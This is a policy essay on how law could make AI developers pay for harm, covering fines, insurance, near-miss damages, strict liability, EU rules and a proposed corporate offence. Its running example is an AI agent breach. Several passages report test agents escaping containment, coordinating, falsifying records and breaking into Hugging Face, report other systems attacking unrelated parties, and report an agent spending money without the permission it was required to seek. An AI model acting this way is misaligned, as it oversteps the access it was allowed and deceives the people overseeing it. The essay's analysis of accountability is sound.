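There is reasonable evidence from workplace safety and pollution that penalties change companies' conduct. Haviland and colleagues (2012), in *A New Estimate of the Impact of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injury Rates*, matched injury claims at Pennsylvania manufacturers with federal safety inspections. Injuries fell by an average of 19–24% a year in the two years after an inspection that led to a penalty. The researchers found no such effect after inspections without a penalty, or at workplaces with more than 250 employees. The fines were usually small, so part of the effect may have come from managers finally attending to a problem. Fined workplaces also tend to have more to fix, which may explain some of the drop in injuries.

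*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from American paper mills. One additional fine reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because mills that had not been fined became more careful. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. The study is probably the most encouraging one for anyone who wants to fine AI developers, but the mills had to measure and report their discharges regularly, so regulators could see most violations. Regulators have no comparable measurements of what AI agents do during tests.

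*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of many kinds of corporate offence and found little evidence that punishment alone deters companies. Combinations of measures, such as inspections and advice backed by sanctions, were more effective.

For data breaches, the evidence mostly concerns costs and disclosure. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents*, Romanosky (2016) analysed more than 12,000 incidents and estimated that a typical one cost the affected company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue. A company that expects to lose so little has no financial reason to spend much more than that on security, even if its customers lose a great deal. Some breaches cost far more. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million over a breach that exposed the data of about 147 million people, though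 that is only about $4 per person.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared American states before and after they began requiring companies to tell people about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Disclosure can embarrass a company into improving its security, but it also lets people protect themselves by cancelling a card, so better security probably accounts for only part of the reduction.

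Neither study tests whether a larger fine makes a company spend more on security or suffer fewer breaches. That would be hard to test because few companies publish their security budgets, and the number of reported breaches can go up because companies have started looking harder for them.

Critics of corporate fines often say that companies treat them as a cost of doing business. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion over privacy violations, and its share price rose on the day the figure leaked. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the settlement to damage the business much, but it does not show that the fine was painless, because Facebook had already told them to expect a fine of $3–5 billion.

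A fine can make behaviour worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, followed ten day-care centres in Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt guilty about being late until they could pay for it. Staff at an AI developer who now treat an escape as an emergency could similarly come to see it as a budgeted expense, but nobody has shown this.

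Becker answers this kind of complaint by treating every punishment as a price. Six months in jail, for example, is the price of stealing a car, measured in time instead of money. On his view, there is nothing wrong with a company paying a fine and carrying on if the fine covers the harm. The complaint must then be either that the fine is too low or that no company should be able to buy the right to do this at all. A $2,500 penalty for the whole Hugging Face attack is plainly too low. The second complaint is an argument for a ban or criminal punishment, and a larger fine would not answer it.

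### Harm that no company can pay for

Raising a penalty stops working once the penalty exceeds what the company has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because they lose everything either way. Lawyers call such a person "judgment proof". Shavell's corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

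Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a new system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $50 million. If it cares only about money, it will not buy the precaution, whether the penalty is $50 billion, $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

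When detection is uncertain, this difficulty arises at lower levels of harm. If the same developer has a 25% chance of getting caught, the right penalty under the formula is $50 billion for $12.5 billion of harm, and more than the company owns for any greater harm.

One solution is to penalise the dangerous act without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. The state can charge the company $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank, and a small company may be able to pay only the second. By the same logic, the developer above would pay $1 billion for running its system without the precaution, which it can afford. Laws that fine developers for not following their own safety frameworks already take this approach, though the fines are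 far smaller. However, the state would need to discover the unsafe act before anything went wrong and know roughly how dangerous it was.

Another solution is compulsory insurance. Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to insure against it voluntarily. As Shavell points out, if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could not deploy a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

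Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else is paying. According to *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), requirements to insure tend to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is and weaken them when insurers cannot. An insurer could check whether a test machine has an internet connection, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the staff on call will understand an alert. No insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, either. Weil's version of the requirement takes effect at deployment, so it would have to be extended to internal testing to cover a case like the July attack.

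### Charging for near misses

Weil's main proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is to make developers pay a form of punitive damages before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk of the disaster.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Split among the hundred, that would give each person $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

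This example leaves out the chance of a near miss. The developer decides whether to deploy the system before it knows whether one will happen. If the chance is only 10%, the developer expects to pay just a tenth of the $2 billion. To charge for the whole risk, a court would have to divide the penalty again, by that chance.

If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $10 million. If the chance of a near miss that the developer can pay for is 1%, the charge for each near miss should be $10 million divided by 0.01, or $1 billion. The developer's expected charge is then $10 million, equal to the expected loss.

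So the method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, says that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but that they are unlikely to be enough if there are only ten. For the $10 trillion example, the charges would be:

| Near misses per catastrophe | Chance of a near miss | Charge for each near miss |
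|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 billion |
| 10 | 0.001% | $1 trillion |

A large developer might survive the first of these charges but could not pay the last, so the judgment-proof problem arises again. The charges are also large enough only if someone notices every near miss and traces it to the developer. If that happens only half the time, each charge has to double.

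#### Estimating the odds

A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. In the example, the charge would be $10 billion if the chance were one in 100,000 and $100 million if it were one in ten million. Probably no expert witness could tell these two chances apart.

The charge for the Hugging Face breach, for example, might be billions of dollars or nothing, depending on whom the jury believed. A plaintiff would say that hundreds of agents escaped, worked together and in some cases falsified records, and that a more capable system behaving like this could do enormous damage. OpenAI could say that a badly configured test led to a limited intrusion with no plausible path to catastrophe.

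Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem, but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk relies at least implicitly on the same estimate. He adds that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how a particular system failed. This is only partly convincing, because a jury has to choose a specific number, while a regulator deciding whether to require a $6 million seal has to judge only whether the seal prevents more than $6 million of expected harm. People who disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred might still agree on the answer to that question.

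Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. They could train a system not to commit small, visible intrusions but leave in place whatever might lead it to do something much worse. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen. He would base the award largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a developer would pay most for failures whose prevention would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The jury would have to estimate that connection as well.

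#### What courts allow

Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs are unlikely to prove in most cases of AI harm. He wants state courts or legislatures to drop this requirement for risks too large to insure, which they probably have the power to do.

They have less freedom over the amount, because the US Constitution limits it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If a victim had lost $5 million, a punitive award of nine times the loss would be $45 million, while a $1 billion charge would be 200 times the loss.

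Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of the actual loss. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million award where the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim far more. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and almost everyone an AI catastrophe might harm would be outside the lawsuit. A civil penalty paid to the state might be a better fit, since the state can act for the whole public, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

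#### Developers out of reach

A heavy penalty in one country gives developers a reason to move to another. Weil thinks this danger is limited, because a foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in the stricter country. But the victims might struggle to collect if the developer had no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries, above all the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that they are practical.

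OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could escape American courts only by giving up their assets and customers in the United States. A foreign company that releases its model weights for anyone to download is harder to penalise, since it can reach American users without owning anything in the country. If such companies pay nothing for the risks they create while their American competitors pay in full, some of the risky work will move to them. The law would then reduce the total risk by less than the change in American developers' behaviour suggests.

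### Insured fines and bounties

A near-miss charge works only if someone discovers the near miss and someone can pay the charge. In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a blog post about reforming criminal law, the economist Robin Hanson describes a system meant to meet both conditions. He later called it the "fine-insured bounty".

The proposal has three parts. Everyone would have to carry insurance that covers their fines for breaking the law, up to at least a few million dollars. Fines would replace prison for nearly every crime, with failure to insure as the main exception. And anyone could investigate a crime and prove it in court for a cash bounty. Insurers and their clients would negotiate how to keep the fines down. For example, a client might accept close monitoring in exchange for a lower premium.

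Hanson wrote the scheme for ordinary crime, but it could also apply to a developer. An insurer facing a $40 million fine would want to inspect the test machines and might insist that someone have the authority to stop each run. Employees, contractors and outside researchers would have a reason to look for breaches. Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing* lists whistleblowers among existing examples of bounty hunters.

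In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson sets the fine by the familiar formula, the harm divided by the chance of detection plus the costs of enforcement. The person who exposes the crime would receive a separate, smaller bounty, which determines how hard people look for crimes. He argues that if bounties were nearly as large as fines, most of the social cost of a crime would come from the effort of chasing it, and legalizing the act might be better. A bounty larger than the fine would be worse still, because people could profit by arranging crimes and then reporting them.

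When the fine is larger than the bounty, the insurer and the hunter can both gain from a private deal. Suppose the fine is $40 million and the bounty is $10 million. If the insurer secretly pays the hunter $25 million to keep quiet, each is $15 million better off and the breach stays hidden. Such deals are risky because the insurer cannot be sure that nobody else has the evidence or that the hunter will not demand more money later. Where the gap is large, Hanson would also ban them, along with most contact between hunters and insurers.

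That prohibition has a drawback that seems especially serious for AI. Someone who expects a crime can no longer easily warn the insurer, and earns a bounty only if the crime happens. Under such a system, an OpenAI employee who understood the alert of 27 June would have made more money by waiting until the agents reached Hugging Face two weeks later. A bounty for reporting unsafe testing, payable before any outsider was harmed, would avoid this problem, but the law would first have to define unsafe testing.

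A reader commenting on Hanson's original post argues that people would treat the insurance premium as the price of breaking the law. This is less of a problem than with a fixed fine, because an insurer can raise the premium of a client that keeps incurring fines, or refuse to renew its cover. But insurers usually set premiums from past claims, and there are hardly any for AI agents that break into other companies.

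Some people want to use the scheme to stop the development of advanced AI. *Fine Insured Bounties as AI Deterrent*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical $1,000 fine for anyone who works on advancing AI, paid directly to whoever reports them. A larger team would then have more members who might report all the others.

Extinction Bounties, an advocacy website, applies Hanson's formula to human extinction. It values a life at $10 million and multiplies by 8.2 billion people, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected cost of $82 billion, before any adjustment for the chance of detection. That is 8,200 times the figure in the $10 trillion example above, which uses the same odds but assumes less harm.

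The site concludes that such fines are far too large to impose and that much smaller ones would be enough. It argues that a fine of $1 million per person for each day of work would persuade talented engineers to choose another career. That may be true, but such a fine works as a ban, so it would not help a government that wants developers to keep testing their models and to do it more safely.

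## Should developers pay even when they were careful?

Suppose OpenAI had taken every sensible precaution in July and its agents had still broken into Hugging Face. The company would owe nothing under negligence but the full cost of the break-in under strict liability. Weil and Porcaro want strict liability for the most advanced AI, and many lawyers disagree. The choice may matter less for the July breach than either side assumes, because American courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss under either rule.

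### How a court would decide the Hugging Face case

If Hugging Face sued for negligence, a court would first ask whether OpenAI owed it a duty of care. This duty is easy to show when carelessness injures someone or damages their property. But *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that the duty covers financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. In the paper's example, a developer's carelessness causes its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, and the customer can recover nothing from the developer. Hugging Face would therefore want to show property damage. It could point to the servers it had to rebuild, but OpenAI would answer that the hardware still worked.

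Under strict liability, the judge would ask instead whether OpenAI's testing was "abnormally dangerous", the modern term for ultrahazardous. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow, requires that the activity create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common use. Few companies test hacking agents with the safeguards off, so the testing is not common. OpenAI's best defence in a negligence case would be that no careful company could have found the flaw that let the agents out. Here that argument would help Hugging Face, because it implies that care does not remove the risk. Hugging Face would have more difficulty showing that the risk was of physical harm.

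A court would ask how careful OpenAI was only in a negligence case. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that when a court treats an AI system as a service, it often measures the provider against the standards of a profession such as medicine or law. Nobody has written such standards for testing hacking agents. In England, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), OpenAI may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably evident. But OpenAI's agents had already escaped in May, and each known escape makes the next one easier to foresee.

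The blog, run by a set of barristers, compares the breach with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine through old shafts that nobody knew were connected to it. The House of Lords made him pay anyway, and the case became the classic authority for strict liability when something dangerous escapes. Later English cases require that the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, though not how it would happen. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into computers, so it would struggle to argue that a break-in was unforeseeable. However, English courts now confine the rule to escapes from land, and according to the blog, they are unlikely to create a new one for AI while negligence can deal with most incidents.

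Hugging Face would also need a loss the court would compensate. Porcaro acknowledges that strict liability for ultrahazardous activities has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm. Unless they did, Hugging Face could collect very little even if it didn't have to prove the developer was careless. An attack that shut down hospital equipment would be a much better test case.

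English claimants might avoid the problem by suing for trespass to goods, which means interfering with someone's property. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026), the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable for deliberately putting spyware on a critic's phones. UK Human Rights Blog reports no known decision on an unintentional intrusion.

### The case for strict liability

Weil's main complaint about negligence is that courts ask too few questions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to judge AI developers just as narrowly, by whether they followed well-established safety practices. In OpenAI's case, courts would ask whether staff had sealed the test machines and responded properly to alerts, but probably not whether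 the company should have run so many hacking agents.

Whether careful developers should pay matters if some risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a test is worth $2 million to a developer and will cause an expected $3 million of harm to others even if staff do everything right. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of that harm, so it runs the test. Under strict liability, it would pay for all of it and expect to lose $1 million, so it would cancel the test or find a safer way to run it.

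Weil thinks developers are in the best position to work out how to make their systems safer. They can redesign a system, pay for research into how it works, or test it longer before release, and under strict liability no regulator has to know which of these is worth the money. Juries would not have to know either, and Porcaro sees an advantage in sparing them from deciphering cutting-edge research. The July breach is mixed evidence for Weil's claim. OpenAI held all the records and could have stopped the tests, but its leaders did not understand the messages between agents. Strict liability would have given them a stronger reason to find out what the messages meant.

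Some evidence suggests that precautions leave a real risk. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without asking, although it was supposed to ask permission before doing anything irreversible. More seriously, The Economist's *Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed the latest OpenAI and Anthropic systems, the systems made 19 attacks on people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. AISI specialises in such tests, but it always allows internet access during them, so stricter isolation might have prevented the attacks.

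The wild-animal analogy fits these incidents better than the blasting analogy because a tiger, unlike dynamite, acts without anyone setting it off. OpenAI's agents likewise had no instructions to attack Hugging Face. The analogy also avoids the problem of proving intent under hacking law, because a tiger's keeper is liable for the harm it does even if the keeper didn't intend it.

A chatbot that mostly does what people ask is less like a tiger. Owners of pets and livestock generally become strictly liable only once they know that a particular animal is unusually dangerous. By analogy, OpenAI might have become strictly liable for its agents after the escapes in May, while a developer whose models had never escaped would still pay only if it had been careless. That would be a narrower change than Weil and Porcaro want.

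### Would it discourage useful work?

Calo told Axios that judges who see AI as useful are unlikely to accept strict liability for it. Many state courts use an older test in which the judge weighs an activity's value to the community. But blasting is still subject to strict liability, even though it is useful. The result would depend heavily on how the judge defined the activity. "Developing AI" sounds far more valuable than "running hacking agents with the safeguards off", although running them that way does show what the models can do.

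Ramakrishnan makes the objection more precise by noting that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm from its work but collects only part of the benefit. For example, the test described earlier might reveal a weakness that thousands of other companies could then fix. The table shows what a careful developer would do in that case and two others.

| Value to the developer | Value to everyone else | Harm that care cannot prevent | Under negligence | Under strict liability | Is the test worth running? |
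|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | None | $3 million | Runs it | Cancels it | No |
| $2 million | $4 million | $3 million | Runs it | Cancels it | Yes |
| $5 million | None | $3 million | Runs it | Runs it and pays | Yes |

Weil would have the government subsidise the public benefits instead of excusing developers from the costs. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help. A developer that received $4 million whether or not it ran the test would still save $1 million by cancelling it. The subsidy would have to depend on running the test, and no government could design such a subsidy for every useful thing a general-purpose model does. Paying for particular safety tests looks more practical, since developers plan them in advance.

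Weil also thinks people exaggerate the danger to innovation, because AI that is as valuable as its supporters believe will still be profitable after developers pay for the harm. That may be true of AI as a whole, but liability could still distort smaller decisions, such as which questions a model answers. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves, it may train the model to refuse far too often.

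His examples of misuse are the hardest cases for strict liability. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for that theft would give it a reason to stop its model from teaching programming. But a developer can prevent a breakout during testing without limiting what the model teaches. The law could apply strict liability to break-ins that nobody told the agent to commit, and a negligence standard to misuse. Porcaro's proposal is broader, since it covers harm from using a model as well as from testing it.

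Ramakrishnan would rather change negligence law. Developers would have a duty to guard against agents doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them, even when the loss is financial. A jury could also infer carelessness from a serious malfunction alone. These changes might help Hugging Face more than strict liability would, because the duty covers financial loss. But OpenAI could still win by persuading the jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan mostly describes the duty as applying to the release of agents, so a court might have to extend it to agents that escape.

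### Contracts, small companies and open models

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball worries about lawsuits against software developers in general. He argues that American innovation has done best where liability was limited, as with Covid vaccines, rocket launches and, above all, software. Ball is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), but he appears to have written the essay before taking that job.

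Ball does not think developers can avoid liability forever. As one compromise, he suggests a safe harbour that would protect developers from lawsuits if they followed industry best practices. He also has a more unusual idea, which is to replace most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems negotiate for each customer. A florist might then get more generous terms than a hospital. A reader commenting on the essay objected that the hard cases involve outsiders who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, but the outsiders would have no say in the terms, and in an internal test there is no customer to negotiate with. He also accepts that his system would not suit catastrophes.

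His vaccine example also supports compensating victims without proof of fault, because Congress limited lawsuits over vaccines but also set up funds for people the vaccines injured. Haykel includes such no-fault compensation among the options for AI agents. It would pay victims faster than a lawsuit, but it would give developers little reason to be careful unless they paid into the fund according to their risk.

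Strict liability could be hardest on small developers, which can neither pay a large award nor buy much insurance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, proposes a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). To try to protect small developers, the bill would cover only general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would also cancel contracts that make smaller companies cover a developer's liability. Existing law would still apply to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

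Stout argues that companies providing access to a model are often best placed to stop misuse, since they can see accounts, payments and queries. Open-weight developers, which publish their model weights for anyone to download, see none of these when other people run the model. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, they would still be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, including harm from versions that other people had modified. Supporters of the bill can reply that nobody can recall published weights, so a developer's last chance to prevent the harm is when it decides whether to release them.

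But open models have benefits that earn their developers nothing. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack when commercial models refused to help. A developer that earned nothing from such uses, but expected to pay for the most harmful ones, might well decide not to publish its model.

### Who pays when several companies are involved?

Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The user, the company that set up the agent, the cloud company that hosted it and the model's developer might each blame another. It is possible that none of them was careless, in which case the victim would get nothing under a negligence rule.

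Several proposals would make companies jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose the loss is $6 million, and the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the company that set up the agent and 20% to the user. The victim can collect all $6 million from the developer, which can then try to recover $3 million from the others. If the company that set up the agent is bankrupt, the developer, rather than the victim, bears that company's $1.8 million share.

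The proposals differ on who belongs in the group. Porcaro would include the hosting company and the user. The Future of Life Institute would include every advanced-AI developer that contributed to the model, but exempt hosts, users and companies that build the model into their own products. Anat Lior told Axios that developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that the others may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

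In an internal test like OpenAI's, the developer has no customer to blame. Responsibility is harder to assign in AISI's tests, because OpenAI and Anthropic made the models but AISI decided to give them internet access. A law that held only developers liable would make OpenAI and Anthropic pay for AISI's decision.

### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance lets a developer pay a yearly premium instead of facing one ruinous award, and it makes victims more likely to be compensated. Victims can also insure themselves. Typical cyber policies cover forensic investigations, system recovery and lost business, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever caused the loss, so a case could reach court even if the victim, like Hugging Face, did not want to sue.

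Claims Journal reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI rather than excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents that involve AI. An agent that breaks in from outside, as OpenAI's did, looks much like an ordinary hacker to the victim's insurer. But if a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses and the agent exposes sensitive data, the policy may not pay, because there may have been no unauthorised access.

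Other reports describe insurers withdrawing cover more widely. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* says insurers have moved towards either explicitly covering AI or excluding it entirely. The law firm Fenwick warns that some insurers reduce cover by interpreting policies more narrowly, which customers may discover only when they make a claim. These reports may differ from Claims Journal's partly because it looked only at cyber insurance.

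Developers can also buy specialist AI policies, but PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* puts their limits at $2 million to $50 million. Such a policy might cover a breach like July's, but $50 million is only 5% of a $1 billion loss. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. Those are the losses a developer would be least able to pay by itself.

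### Proposed laws and the new EU rules

The Future of Life Institute's bill would not have helped Hugging Face, because it applies only to harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

By Weil's account, Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which he helped design, has no such threshold. The developer would have to pay if the victim proved that the AI's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If the tort required a state of mind, the court would presume the AI had the one it would infer from the same conduct by a person, unless the developer could rebut this. The bill fits internal tests awkwardly because the developer is also the user, as OpenAI was in July. If OpenAI could reasonably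 have foreseen the break-in, the bill's rule might not apply, and Hugging Face would have to prove negligence.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would let people sue AI developers under principles from product liability, the law on defective goods. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability generally requires a company to have sold or distributed something. It therefore does not cover harm from stolen models or models that a developer uses internally.

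The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has a similar gap. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the developer was careless. The court must presume a defect if the developer withholds relevant evidence or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. UK Human Rights Blog therefore calls the regime "qualified strict liability".

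The directive would probably not cover a breach during internal testing, because a developer is exempt if it proves that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, which can include a company's use of software it made for itself. A developer in Paris that ran part of its business with an unreleased agent could therefore be liable. It is less clear whether a test counts as commercial use, and a test on American servers does not appear to count. The exemption could also protect a developer if thieves stole a model that it had never released or used commercially in the EU.

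Even for a product on the EU market, the directive lets individuals claim only for injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data they do not use professionally. A hobbyist might have a claim if an agent deleted their files, but would not if it only copied them.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into their own laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third had published drafts by June. The European Commission proposed similar rules for AI harm to businesses but withdrew them in 2025. A European company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue under national law.

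## Should a developer face criminal charges?

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face could go to prison. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the breach are civil, and no existing crime clearly fits the company's conduct. Slabe proposes a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. A trial would mostly be about whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which seems the right question. But Britain already has similar offences for bribery, tax evasion and fraud, and very few cases have reached a jury.

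### Why no existing crime fits

A company can act only through people, so criminal law normally attributes to it both the act and the guilty mind of someone who works for it. American federal courts use a rule called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". If an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and means to benefit the company, the company is guilty too.

English law is narrower. For most of the 20th century, prosecutors usually had to show that the offender was senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind and will". CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that Parliament first relaxed this test for economic crimes. Since 29 June 2026, a company has been guilty of any crime a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) adds that good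 compliance procedures are no defence.

Both countries' rules start with a human offender. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, hacking laws require intent, and an AI is neither an employee nor a manager. OpenAI staff's knowledge was also spread among several teams, which dealt with different warnings between May and July. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) points out that respondeat superior passes only a single employee's misconduct on to the company. If no individual did anything wrong, the company is not guilty, even if its employees' combined conduct was dangerous.

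The same gap appeared in 2018, when a self-driving Uber car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the backup driver, who appears to have been looking down before the crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Existing law could still apply to some AI disasters. The legal publisher Chambers gives the example of a senior manager in charge of operational safety who commits gross negligence manslaughter. The company would now be guilty as well. An English prosecutor might bring such a case if an escaped AI agent shut down hospital equipment and a patient died.

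### The offence Slabe proposes

Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant company developed and deployed the system. They would not have to prove knowledge or intent by any person or AI. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

In the Hugging Face case, the dollar threshold could decide the outcome before anyone discussed precautions. Slabe does not suggest a figure, and Hugging Face's disclosure gave no cost. A threshold of $5,000, the usual minimum for a civil claim under federal hacking law, would probably cover the attack, but the $1 billion threshold in the Future of Life Institute's liability bill would not. A high threshold would exempt most of the near misses that worry Slabe, while a low one would criminalize many small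 intrusions.

OpenAI could hardly dispute that it developed and deployed the agents. Slabe counts internal use as deployment, so it would not matter that OpenAI never released the research model. His wording also seems to cover a stolen model if the developer had already used it internally. If thieves used that model to cause serious harm, the developer would have to prove that it had guarded the weights properly. The offence also covers misuse by customers, because the AI only has to contribute materially to the harm.

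The main dispute would be over precautions. The arguments about the June alert, the July restart and the unknown flaw would be much the same as in a negligence case, except that OpenAI would bear the burden of proof. If the offence followed its British model, the court would judge the precautions in place at the time of the attack, so OpenAI's later improvements would not count. Anthropic might find its three intrusions harder to defend, because it had left the test environments unsealed by mistake.

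#### Who has to prove what

Suppose the jurors think there is a 60% chance that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate. They should acquit in an ordinary criminal trial, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But they should convict under Slabe's offence, because OpenAI would have failed to show that its precautions were probably reasonable.

Slabe would reverse the burden of proof because the company has the evidence. The July breach supports him, since OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine. But a jury could then convict a company despite serious doubts about its guilt. That seems easier to accept for a company than for a person who might go to prison. The US Supreme Court has allowed states to make defendants prove some defences, for example in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), so the reversal is probably constitutional if the law is carefully written.

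Congress could not use a new offence to punish OpenAI for the July attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### The laws behind the proposal

Slabe bases the structure of his proposed offence on section 199 of the UK's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*. Section 199 applies to organisations that meet at least two of three tests: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. Such an organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits fraud to benefit it or its clients, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures or that it was reasonable to have none.

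He also cites cases to show that the idea already exists in American law. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers whose companies had broken food and drug law, first in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and again in *United States v. Park* (1975). The officers could be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known about it. Park, who ran a supermarket chain with rats in a warehouse, was fined $250. Slabe's more recent example is TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 to crimes that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

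| Rule | Who can be guilty | What prosecutors must prove | How precautions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 199 | Large organisations | Someone acting for the organisation committed fraud to benefit it or its clients | The organisation must prove that its procedures were reasonable |
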